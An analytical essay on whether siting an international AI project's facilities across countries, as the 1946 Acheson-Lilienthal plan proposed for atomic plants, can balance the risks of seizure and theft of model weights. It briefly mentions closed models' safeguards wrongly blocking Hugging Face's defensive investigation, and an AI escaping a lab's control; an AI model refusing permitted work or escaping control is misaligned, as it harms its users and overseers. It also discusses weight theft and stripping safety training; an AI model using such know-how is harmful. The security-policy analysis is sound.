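# Copyable AI model weights and training recipes, and whether spreading facilities across countries can balance the risk of seizure

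## The 1946 balancing argument and what an AI project would have to protect

Geographic balancing means siting jointly owned facilities in several countries so that no host state gains an advantage by seizing the facilities on its territory. It comes from a plan for atomic energy that five consultants wrote for the US State Department in early 1946. The same idea could apply to an international AI project in which several governments would jointly own and run some of the most capable AI systems. As under the atomic plan, a host state could one day seize the facilities it hosts. But the project's most valuable assets would include computer files and working methods, which a thief could copy without removing anything.

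### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and the other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After about seven weeks the board delivered its plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), soon known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The board offered it as "a place to begin", and Byrnes published it as a basis for discussion without adopting it as policy.

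The board proposed a new body under the United Nations, the Atomic Development Authority, to control the world's uranium and thorium. The Authority would also own and run every plant the board classed as dangerous, chiefly those that made material usable in bombs. Safer work, such as research with small reactors, would stay in national or private hands under licence. Acheson's committee thought an agency with its own plants and laboratories was more likely to provide security than one that only inspected national programmes.

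The plan never came into force. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, added sanctions that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the result. The commission dissolved in 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a 2021 study of these negotiations, concludes that radical schemes to control a powerful technology can win broad support, but that the support may be thin and cynical. Because the plan never took effect, the balancing argument has no record of success or failure, and one can judge it only by examining its reasoning.

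### How the balance would have worked

In Section III of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board suggested that the Authority's charter itself should specify where plants and stockpiles would go, to keep a strategic balance among nations. The board saw this as insurance in case the United Nations or the Authority collapsed, or a government seized a plant.

The starting point was badly unbalanced because Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the explosive material, and Los Alamos, which made the bombs, were all in the United States. The board thought that, at first, other countries could seek security only by trusting American intentions or starting secret programmes of their own. They would begin to feel safer only when the Authority ran similar dangerous plants inside their borders.

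The board did not expect the Authority to defend its own property. It thought that no international force could hold a plant against the host country's army, and that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". It relied instead on the plants in other countries. If one nation seized the installations on its soil, the others could take over comparable installations on theirs. In the section on the transition period, the board acknowledged that a breakdown would leave the United States time to take over the available facilities and prepare for atomic war. The proposal for cooperation thus included a plan for its failure, in which every host would take the plants it had and no nation would start far ahead.

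Equal plants would not have been enough for this. Suppose each site also held a large store of bomb-grade material. The government that moved first could then build weapons before its neighbours had organised a reply, and their plants would count for little. The board added what it called auxiliary devices to close this gap:

- The Authority would design its plants to be as little dangerous as possible.
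- It would keep stockpiles as small as economics and engineering allowed.
- Where practicable it would denature the material (mix it so that it could not go straight into a bomb) or hold it in low concentrations.

The board estimated that, under these conditions, a government that seized a plant would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to matter in a war. This delay depended largely on the rules on stocks. It would have been shorter if the Authority had let its stores grow or kept them in concentrated form. The board gave the figure as a judgement and included no calculation for it in that chapter.

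The remaining element is warning. A takeover of an international plant is public, with soldiers at the gate and a foreign staff that can no longer work. The board called it an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal" and gave great weight to simple, vivid signals because it was thinking of public opinion. A government that has to rouse its citizens and allies needs an event that nobody can explain away. Everyone would also know from the takeover when the year began.

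The balance had an economic cost. The dangerous plants would also generate power, so countries short of coal or oil would have wanted them most, but the board insisted that strategy should decide which countries received one. A host country could then choose the site within its borders and take the electricity as it left the plant. The board contemplated something like an auction among interested nations only for the harmless power stations.

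### Four properties the argument depends on

This reasoning holds for an asset with four properties. The board could assume all four with little comment because plants and fissile material have them by nature or through careful management.

Balancing works only if the asset can be divided among sites. A kilogram of plutonium can be stored in only one country at a time, and a reactor stands in one place, so a host that seizes its site gets only that site's share. If each plant had contained everything the Authority owned, spreading the plants over more countries would have created more places where one government could take it all.

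Other countries must be able to see that an asset has been seized, and using it must take time. Both conditions are needed because a warning helps little if the weapons are ready the next morning, and without a warning a year's delay could pass unnoticed. The board planned for international plants, so that no government could take control of one without an open breach, and for small, diluted stocks, so that making weapons from them would take time.

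Finally, the other members must keep a comparable share. Divisibility doesn't guarantee this, since an asset can be divided very unequally, as the geography of 1946 showed. A comparable share also makes the year of warning useful, because the other members could spend it running their own plants. The board wrote that, under its conditions, none of the "major powers" need feel insecure, but it did not dwell on the position of small countries. A small country with no plant on its territory would see the same danger signal and have the same year, but it would depend on a friendly country that hosted one.

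A weakness in one property is hard to make up for with strength in the others. If taking the asset leaves no trace, a long delay helps the taker, who can use that time undisturbed. If the asset is usable at once, other countries may hold an equal share and still lose to a surprise attack.

### Why the board treated knowledge differently

All of this concerns physical facilities, but the American lead in 1946 also depended on knowledge. In Section IV of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board traced the monopoly to "knowledge, and physical facilities" and treated the two separately, holding that they raised quite different considerations.

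Facilities could move only slowly, because the Authority would have to take over the American plants, build parallel ones abroad and train people to run them. The members could schedule these steps over a period of years. Throughout the transition the United States would still have plants on its own soil. The board pointed out that the country would therefore be in a favourable position if the scheme broke down halfway.

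Knowledge cannot be balanced this way by dividing it among countries, and it cannot be taken back once disclosed. The board proposed to release it in stages until it became general. Acheson's committee outlined at least four stages in the letter that accompanies Barnard and colleagues' report. The first disclosures would let the UN commission and the national legislatures judge whether the plan could work. Once the Authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining science. The industrial know-how would follow when the Authority was ready to run production plants. Knowledge of how to build the bomb would come last, when the Authority took up research on explosives.

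The board and the committee both tried to estimate how much time the early disclosures would save a rival. The committee thought that a country able to build a bomb in five years might save up to a year, and it doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could build one that quickly. The board was less definite, saying that a rival might save a year or so, or no significant time, depending on plans and knowledge that the board could not see. It could accept this uncertainty because even a rival who had all the theory would need a major programme, "surely lasting many years", to produce a bomb. The board also distinguished between knowledge that people can pass on in speech or writing and the skill that comes only from making the weapons. It expected the early disclosures to convey almost none of that skill.

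This reflected the view, which Summerscales, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, attributes largely to Oppenheimer, that international control had to rest on something other than keeping secrets. The board planned to rely on control of uranium, because no one could build a weapon without the ore, however much they knew, and in 1946 it seemed rare enough to control. Since the board intended to control the material strictly, it could be relaxed about knowledge. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium, and the idea of owning every mine lost its appeal.

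Its doubts about secrecy were already proving correct. While the diplomats prepared their negotiations, the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb with information its spies had taken from Los Alamos. Spreading plants across countries would not have prevented this, because the spies could pass on what they learned without seizing the laboratory or depriving it of the information.

### What an AI project would own

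An international AI project would have three kinds of asset to protect.

**Compute** means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. It resembles the plants of 1946 fairly closely, because a data centre is at a known location and a host country that seizes one gets only the machines inside it.

**Model weights** are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as files. Training adjusts these numbers step by step, which takes a very large number of chips for a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached). Once training ends, the numbers can stay fixed. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model without repeating any of the work that produced it.

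The **training recipe** is everything that went into producing the model apart from the machines: the methods, code, choice and preparation of data, and staff know-how. People in the field often call its valuable parts algorithmic secrets. Some of the recipe is recorded in documents and software, and some is known only to the people who did the work. Unlike a copy of the weights, which gives its holder one model, the recipe helps its holder train the next one.

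The weights are small relative to their value. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers just described, takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter and fits on a single drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second network connection would transfer the file in about thirteen minutes.

Model weights have been carried by hand. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. According to the passage, which van der Weij quotes in a forum post, the briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for installation on the laboratory's supercomputer, Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, but the laboratory did not say in its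 announcement how the model got there. Venado is a large fixed installation, with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor-and-graphics chips and liquid cooling, according to the same announcement, while the weights could be carried in by hand. OpenAI still had the model after delivering it.

That last fact separates two events that the 1946 argument groups together. **Seizure** is a host state's open takeover of a jointly owned facility on its soil. **Covert copying** is secretly copying the weights or the recipe while the facility appears to run as agreed. Only the host can seize a site, but a copy could go to the host, another member, an outside power that has bribed an engineer, or the engineer. A government could also do both, copying first so that it loses nothing if the seizure goes badly. Plutonium can leave a plant secretly too, but the plant then has less of it, and a careful enough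 count will show a gap. Copying a file leaves the original complete, so a count of what remains shows no gap, and any warning would have to come from detecting the act of copying.

The board of 1946 could divide what it had to control into facilities, which it could balance across countries, and knowledge, which it could disclose. Compute fits fairly easily into the first group. The training recipe looks like knowledge, but following the 1946 approach and disclosing it to every member would give each of them the methods for building a rival model at home. Weights fit neither group well. They are a finished product, like a stockpile, that anyone with the right equipment can use, but they can also be copied like a formula, so many places can each hold a complete set.

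The members of an AI project would settle part of this themselves when they decided how many sites should hold the weights and in what form. Geographic balancing suits an asset that can be divided among its hosts, cannot be taken without the others noticing, needs time before it can be used, and leaves the other members with a comparable share if one host seizes its part. Before choosing, the members would have to work out which of these properties model weights and training recipes lack, a question that the board, which was considering plutonium, never had to ask.

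## The case for few sites, since one compromised site yields the whole model

A site that runs a large AI model normally has the complete weights, so a thief has to succeed at only one site. Each extra site gives the thief another chance. People who worry most about theft conclude that a project should keep its weights in very few places and guard those places heavily.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND (2024) called it critical to bring all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this step and a thief can get around an otherwise thorough defence if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study of how governments could check one another's compliance with an AI treaty, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it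 promising to stop weights from leaving a data centre and monitor it closely. Each additional data centre with a copy would need the same monitoring.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) applies this thinking to a proposed joint international project to build advanced AI, which would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth. It also allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, but says this would bring "further tradeoffs for security and control". AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a possible facility of this kind, modelled on the rooms where American defence agencies handle classified material. It would have thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers with no outside connection, and staff could not bring in phones or fitness trackers.

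Using few sites also makes some defences easier. Because the files are large, a project can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the building. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to copy, compared with thirteen minutes on the fast connection described earlier. A project with five sites would have to send every new version of the model to each of them, so it would need an approved way for the whole file to leave.

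The number of people with access matters too. Some experts the RAND team interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people, perhaps in the low tens, are authorized to access them. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, it would be hard to run five sites with separate technical crews and stay within that limit.

### What a host gains by seizing its site

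The table compares three arrangements for a project with five equal sites, each in a different country. In all three, one country seizes the site it hosts. In the middle row, that site is the only one with the weights.

| Arrangement | What the taker gains | What the others keep |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, one fifth at each site | One fifth of the plutonium | Four fifths of the plutonium |
| Weights at one site only | The whole model | No copy of the model |
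| Weights at all five sites | The whole model | The whole model, in four copies |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also contrasts finite nuclear materials with knowledge or software that people can copy indefinitely.

The table covers only seizure by a host. A criminal group or a state outside the project could also secretly copy the weights from any site that has them, while the members kept their own model. The bottom row looks like the fairest result because every host ends up with the same thing, and the argument for giving every member a full copy is based on it. But it is the worst of the three rows against theft, because there are five sites to steal from.

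### How the risk grows with the number of sites

Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in any year, independently of the others. The 5 per cent is illustrative, not an estimate. With a yearly risk of *p* at each of *n* sites, the chance that at least one site loses the weights in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Sites with the weights | Chance of a loss in one year | Chance of a loss within ten years | Yearly risk per site that would keep the total at 5% |
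|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 64% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | 0.5% |

The last column shows the drawback of spreading. To be as safe overall as a project with one site, a project with five would have to make each site about five times as secure, while splitting its money and its best security staff among them.

Under the same assumptions, spreading plutonium has the opposite effect. Moving from one site to five leaves the expected loss at 5 per cent of the stock each year, but cuts the chance of losing all of it in a year from 5 per cent to about three in ten million. Thieves would have to succeed at all five sites to take all the plutonium, whereas they need to succeed at only one to get a model's weights.

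The weakest assumption here is that each site's risk of compromise is independent. The sites would probably run much of the same software, and a flaw in it would expose all of them at once. The RAND report cites WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. It also counts 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses to encrypt its traffic.

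Extra sites add less risk when some of the flaws are shared by every site. A thief who can exploit the common software can also get into a project with only one site, so extra sites add nothing to that part of the risk. If 3 points of each site's 5 per cent yearly risk came from shared flaws and 2 from local causes such as a bribed technician, five sites would have a combined yearly risk of about 12 per cent, not 23. Installing different software at each site would stop one flaw from exposing them all, but it would also give a thief who needs only one copy more programs to search for a weakness.

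Each additional host country adds local risks, and the most important is the host government, which can reach the building, the power supply, the staff and their families. Most of the RAND analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to take the weights in secret. The analysis adds that an organisation will have a much harder time protecting weights in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Its list of 38 ways to steal weights includes armed break-in and military takeover.

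The risk would therefore differ from one country to another. If four sites each had a 5 per cent yearly risk of compromise and a fifth had 20 per cent, the yearly risk that at least one would be compromised would be about 35 per cent, or about 19 per cent without the fifth. A project that chose its hosts for security could leave out the fifth, but one that chose them for political balance might have to include the country that most worried the other members.

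### RAND's five security levels

The risk at a single site depends on who is trying to get in. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
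| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guarded data centres, a log of sensitive access, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
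| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends on how much a state wants the weights. The RAND team thought leading states could mount SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year but reserved their greatest efforts for a handful of targets. In 2024 it judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

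The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could significantly hinder the most capable states. Nevo later told AI Frontiers that SL5's extreme rules would affect only small groups, since most lab work does not require direct access to the full weights. He also said a project would need SL5 only if it was important enough that keeping out rival states' top operations was critical. A joint project building frontier models would probably meet that condition.

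### Where developers stood in late 2026

Lisa Thiergart estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was her own judgement, since the companies do not publish where they are on the scale.

Documents from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are broadly consistent with her estimate. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a company document, summarises the appendix on protecting weights. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company acknowledged that it did not meet the higher standard and said no other frontier developer did either. These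 protections fall somewhere around SL3 on RAND's scale, though SL3 also covers insiders.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, aims to protect weights against "most attackers" but does not guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future ones. In May 2026 the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on corresponding physical security. Anthropic added separate goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own, and gave itself until July 2027 to complete most of a longer list of improvements.

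Anthropic recommends stronger protections for the industry than its own. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the recommendations refer to SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

Insiders are hard to guard against because training a large model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The laboratory's first line of defence is to give access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it.

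Commercial developers also have reasons to spread their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists models that customers could use through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from the company. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. It also expects weights to become a more attractive target as developers close off other ways of obtaining a model's abilities. An international project with no customers could avoid some of this exposure by keeping its models in one place.

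AI laboratories may still need outside help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and concluded that laboratories face threats from states that no single company can address alone. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets as the top priority. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they disclosed that the firm could profit from several of the recommendations.

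These findings suggest that a project should concentrate its limited security expertise in one place, but also that one place might not be enough against the strongest attackers. If a determined state had a 90 per cent chance of stealing the model from any given site, using five sites instead of one would raise its overall chance only from 90 per cent to almost 100. Concentration would make a large difference against such a state only if it also made the remaining site much harder to break into.

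### The record of confirmed thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. The RAND team, however, counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press coverage of leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral one in 2024. The two findings are compatible if a leak by someone who had received the files legitimately does not count as theft.

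In a later incident at Anthropic, in April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models, according to ai.rud.is. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access the day it learned of it and reported that nobody had accessed any weights. The weak point was at a supplier, and this kind of exposure grows with the number of organisations connected to a model.

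The short public record is only weak evidence that weights are safe. According to the RAND team, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about never became public.

### The danger from a single host

A project with one site has no geographic balance. If the host government seizes the site, it gets the complete model and can run it immediately on the machines in the same building. The other members may still have their own data centres, but no copy of the model to run in them. They would get the "danger signal" that the board of 1946 valued, but not the year to respond. Spreading the weights reduces this danger of capture by one host but creates more places to steal them from.

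Many who recommend concentration were writing for owners who did not face this trade-off. The RAND team was advising companies, so it gave most attention to secret theft by outsiders and insiders. AI Frontiers considered a US government project on US soil, where the host would already own the model, and focused mainly on rivals such as China.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, also assumed an American project. She warned that a centralised project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than leaving development to private companies would. She listed both the theft of weights and an internal power grab among the crises to prepare for, without ranking the two. An internal power grab is the closest domestic equivalent to capture by a host country.

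Scher and Thiergart were concerned with states that might cheat on an agreement, so they treated the host as a possible adversary. They proposed inspections and strong security, which could expose a violation but could not stop an army from seizing the building. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* describes something closer to a jointly owned project. It justifies the consortium's high security by the risks of misuse, accidental leaks and theft, because even a model designed to be safe could be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it.

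The 1946 board gave more weight to seizure than to theft, because it believed no international guard could stop a host country's army and because a thief at one plant could take only what that plant held. The first reason also applies to model weights, but the second does not, since a thief at one site could copy the whole model.

Choosing a host that can protect the weights also conflicts with choosing one that would not take them. If a site can approach SL5 only with help from national security agencies, the best protector is a state with powerful agencies, and that state would also be well placed to seize the site or copy its contents. A small neutral country would seem less threatening to the other members, but it might not be able to keep out a major power's spies. Hardware that protects the weights from the host would ease this conflict if it worked.

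Whether spreading is worthwhile depends on how likely a seizure is and how much worse it would be than a theft. In the illustration above, moving from one site to five raises the yearly risk of theft by about 18 percentage points. Suppose that the host of a single site has a 1 per cent chance of seizing it in any year, and that with five sites a seizure would do no harm because the others would still have the model. Spreading would then be worthwhile only if seizure of the only site were at least about 18 times as harmful as a theft. If the chance of seizure were 5 per cent, it would have to be between three and four times as harmful. With the mixture of shared and local risks described earlier, and a 1 per cent chance of seizure, it would have to be about seven times as harmful.

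A government that expects to host the site has little reason to fear seizure, so it will see additional sites mostly as an added risk of theft. A government that never expects to host may think seizure would permanently end its place in the project, and may consider that much worse than another party stealing a copy. The members could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the number of sites.

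As a middle option, the members could use two sites in rival countries. In the illustration, the yearly risk of theft would be about 10 per cent, and if either host seized its site, the other would still have the whole model. That would balance the two hosts against each other, but the remaining members would have no copy in their own countries and would depend on one of the hosts to share it.

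## The case for giving every member a full copy

Easy copying makes each extra site a danger, but it also supports giving every member a full copy. If every member already holds the model, a host that seizes its site gets nothing the others lack.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for other nations to have similar plants and materials at home so that a seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". Copied weights serve that aim better than divided plutonium. After a seizure under the atomic plan, the other hosts would still have had to take over their own plants and start making weapons, so a government that hesitated would have fallen behind. Members with full copies could keep running the model they already had. Even the smallest member could have a copy for the price of a drive, though it would still need computers to run it.

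Full copies would also remove one motive for covert copying, because a government has no reason to bribe an engineer for a file it already has. Members would therefore depend less on warning and delay.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because it applies the 1946 test to an asset the board never considered. People have defended parts of it, but most of them wanted something slightly different.

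### Who argues for shared models

Bengio came closest in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), where he proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies to develop AI that would defend against dangerous AI systems. If one of these democracies collapsed, he argued, the remaining countries would have "comparable AI power" and could maintain a balance. This is close to the 1946 argument, with political collapse in place of seizure. He reasoned similarly that an AI that escaped one laboratory's control would face several others at least as capable. But his balance depends on the laboratories sharing their progress while trying different approaches, and he did not propose that they all hold the same weights. He also wanted them to keep their advances secret from the rest of the world.

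*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project with allied governments and companies. Under one option, the project would send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country. The licensees would adapt the model and sell access to it at home, while inspectors watched for copying and dangerous retraining. The paper compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, but the comparison is too favourable. Low-enriched uranium cannot go straight into a bomb, and a power station has to order more as it uses it up. A licensee with the weights would have the finished product and could keep using it after falling out with the supplier.

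A full copy appeals to countries that depend on someone else's model because it would make them independent of the supplier. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes what happened to European users of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in software. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave access to organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, and the order stood until 1 July. The US government used its authority over a company on its soil, without seizing a building, and the Europeans had no copy to fall back on. The paper concludes that medium-sized economies should build frontier models together, which would guarantee the members access to their own models.

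Others would make the models available to everyone. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) called for an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory that would train base models and give them away as public infrastructure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) described open weights, which anyone may download, as one of the most viable routes to national AI capacity for countries that cannot train large models. Ukraine based its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma because it wanted to own the part it adapted, according to a Ukrainian contributor's foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report. These proposals would reduce dependence, but they would also give the model to people outside any agreement.

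### When outsiders obtain a copy

Giving every member a full copy protects the members only from one another, and it gives outsiders more places to steal the model from. Gekker and colleagues warned that such a theft could erase years of technological advantage and give the thief a version without any restrictions.

How much this matters depends on what the members wanted. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney respond to a theory that rival states would sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects to avoid being dominated. They doubt that the first country to build a superhuman AI would necessarily dominate the rest, partly because others could steal it. They predicted that China might stay competitive with stolen weights even if its own industry could not keep up. A stolen copy evens out what two rivals hold just as a gift would. A project that wanted only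 to stop one country from dominating the others could therefore accept theft by a rival state more easily than theft by a criminal group, which adds a new danger without balancing anything.

Supporters of open weights reply that wide access makes defenders stronger. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It concedes that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. They included Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted.

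A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supports the signatories' case. After OpenAI's agents broke in, the company tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A member with its own copy would have the same advantage, because it could keep using the model during an attack even if a supplier refused to help. The signatories also argue that many independent researchers will find and fix a model's flaws, but this applies less well to a project that gives copies only to governments.

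Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied that broad access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy even in the best case. If he is right, the members could all hold the same model and still be unable to stop an epidemic that an outsider started with a stolen copy.

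*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this dispute mathematically. Each group finds a substitute for a withheld AI model at a constant yearly rate λ, by developing one, stealing one or using a competitor's. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the AI model's full benefit that an immediate release would add for that group at that date. At the paper's illustrative baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, release would add about 39 per cent of the full benefit for the adversaries after one year and 50 per cent for the defenders. It would add nearly all of the benefit for opportunists with almost no other way to get a substitute.

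For an international project, the calculation favours full copies as long as only the members receive them. Members that could not have built or stolen a comparable model would gain the most, and the strongest member would gain the least. But if a copy reached the public, the largest gain would go to people whom secrecy had kept out almost entirely, such as small-time criminals. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and found that each was best under some assumptions, not that release was generally better.

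### When one site has a newer version

Full copies keep members equal only while everyone has the same version, and a new model exists first at the site that trained it. Suppose five members hold version 4. The training site has finished version 5, which the others will receive in three months, after testing. The host country then seizes the site. It can run version 5 that day, while the others still have version 4 and must train the next version themselves. Assume they have the chips and the recipe to do so in three months.

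If every later version also takes three months, the host stays one version ahead as long as both sides keep working. The result is worse if each model speeds up work on its successor. The table shows a case where version 6 takes three months to develop from version 5, version 7 takes two more months and version 8 takes only one.

| Months after the seizure | Host's newest version | Other members' newest version |
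|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |

The other members always reach each version three months after the host, but by the sixth month they are two versions behind. A commenter who defended the sabotage theory under Wildeford and Delaney's article similarly argued that if AI development accelerates, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. Wildeford and Delaney thought a sudden jump might never come. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States, and they saw progress as gradual enough for the lead to stay manageable. Equal copies with occasional delays would work tolerably well if progress is that gradual, but badly if it accelerates.

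Even a temporary lead could do damage if the new version were much better at breaking into computers. The host would have three months to find flaws in the other members' systems before they could look for the same flaws with an equally good model.

The members could agree that nobody may use a new version until everyone has received it. That would control use in normal times, but the training site would still have the finished model and the partly trained versions saved during training. A government prepared to seize the site would ignore the rule. Faster delivery would shorten the training site's lead but leave less time to test a model before five governments had it.

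Rotating the training site would give each host a turn at having the newest version. This looks fair over several years, but one country would still be ahead at any given moment. A host near the end of its turn might be tempted to seize the model before the lead passed to a rival, though it would then lose its share of everything the project made afterwards. Rotation would also require a data centre large enough for frontier training in every country that took a turn.

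Distributed training, in which several data centres train one model together, could reduce the problem more directly. In a common version, each data centre trains its own complete copy of the weights for a while. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the result. No site could get far ahead without the others noticing that it had stopped exchanging updates. Several AI laboratories already train across multiple data centres, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hoped that the method would let European countries pool their computers, but cautioned that nobody had demonstrated the most attractive newer techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. A member without a large data centre would still have to wait for the finished weights.

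None of these arrangements covers what a member does with its copy at home. A member could secretly train the model further and end up with a better one than the shared version. Amodei, writing about China, warned that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained secretly and gave only to its armed forces and security services. Full copies would give every member an advanced starting point for such a programme.

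### Parity without joint control

Full copies give members parity, meaning that each can do whatever the others can. But they prevent joint control, under which a member can do certain things only if enough of the others agree. A government with the weights and its own computers does not need anyone's permission.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members, in which the United States holds 52 per cent of the votes. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims requires two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States or any four founders acting together could block such a decision. The leaders of every founding country would also have switches to shut down the project's data centres. If each founder had a usable copy, the members would give up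 much of this shared control, because one government could deploy or retrain the model by itself and the switches would not affect machines outside the project.

A member could also remove the safeguards. Gomes cited an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used a company's paid service, so closed weights are not a complete defence, but a company can close an account, and nobody can do that with open weights. CBS News found more than 8,000 models when it searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for models whose users have removed the tendency to refuse requests. The other members could detect such changes only by monitoring every machine that ran a copy, and that burden led Scher and Thiergart to favour few locations.

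Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey wanted a partnership to give its members secure access to models and influence over how they are trained and overseen, and how fast development proceeds. A government with a full copy would control its own model but have almost no influence over the other members' models. If testers found a dangerous fault after delivery, the project could ask members to stop using that version but could not force them to.

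The scheme therefore suits governments that mainly fear domination by another member, but not those that want to keep some uses of the model out of every country's reach, including their own. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, listed destructive chaos caused by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones as catastrophic risks. Full copies would reduce the danger of concentration within the project but increase the danger of chaos outside it. Distributing them is also hard to reverse. A project that starts with joint control can distribute copies later, but one that starts with full copies could restore joint control over those models only if every member gave up all its copies and could convince the others that it had.

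## The case for dividing custody so that no member can unlock the weights alone

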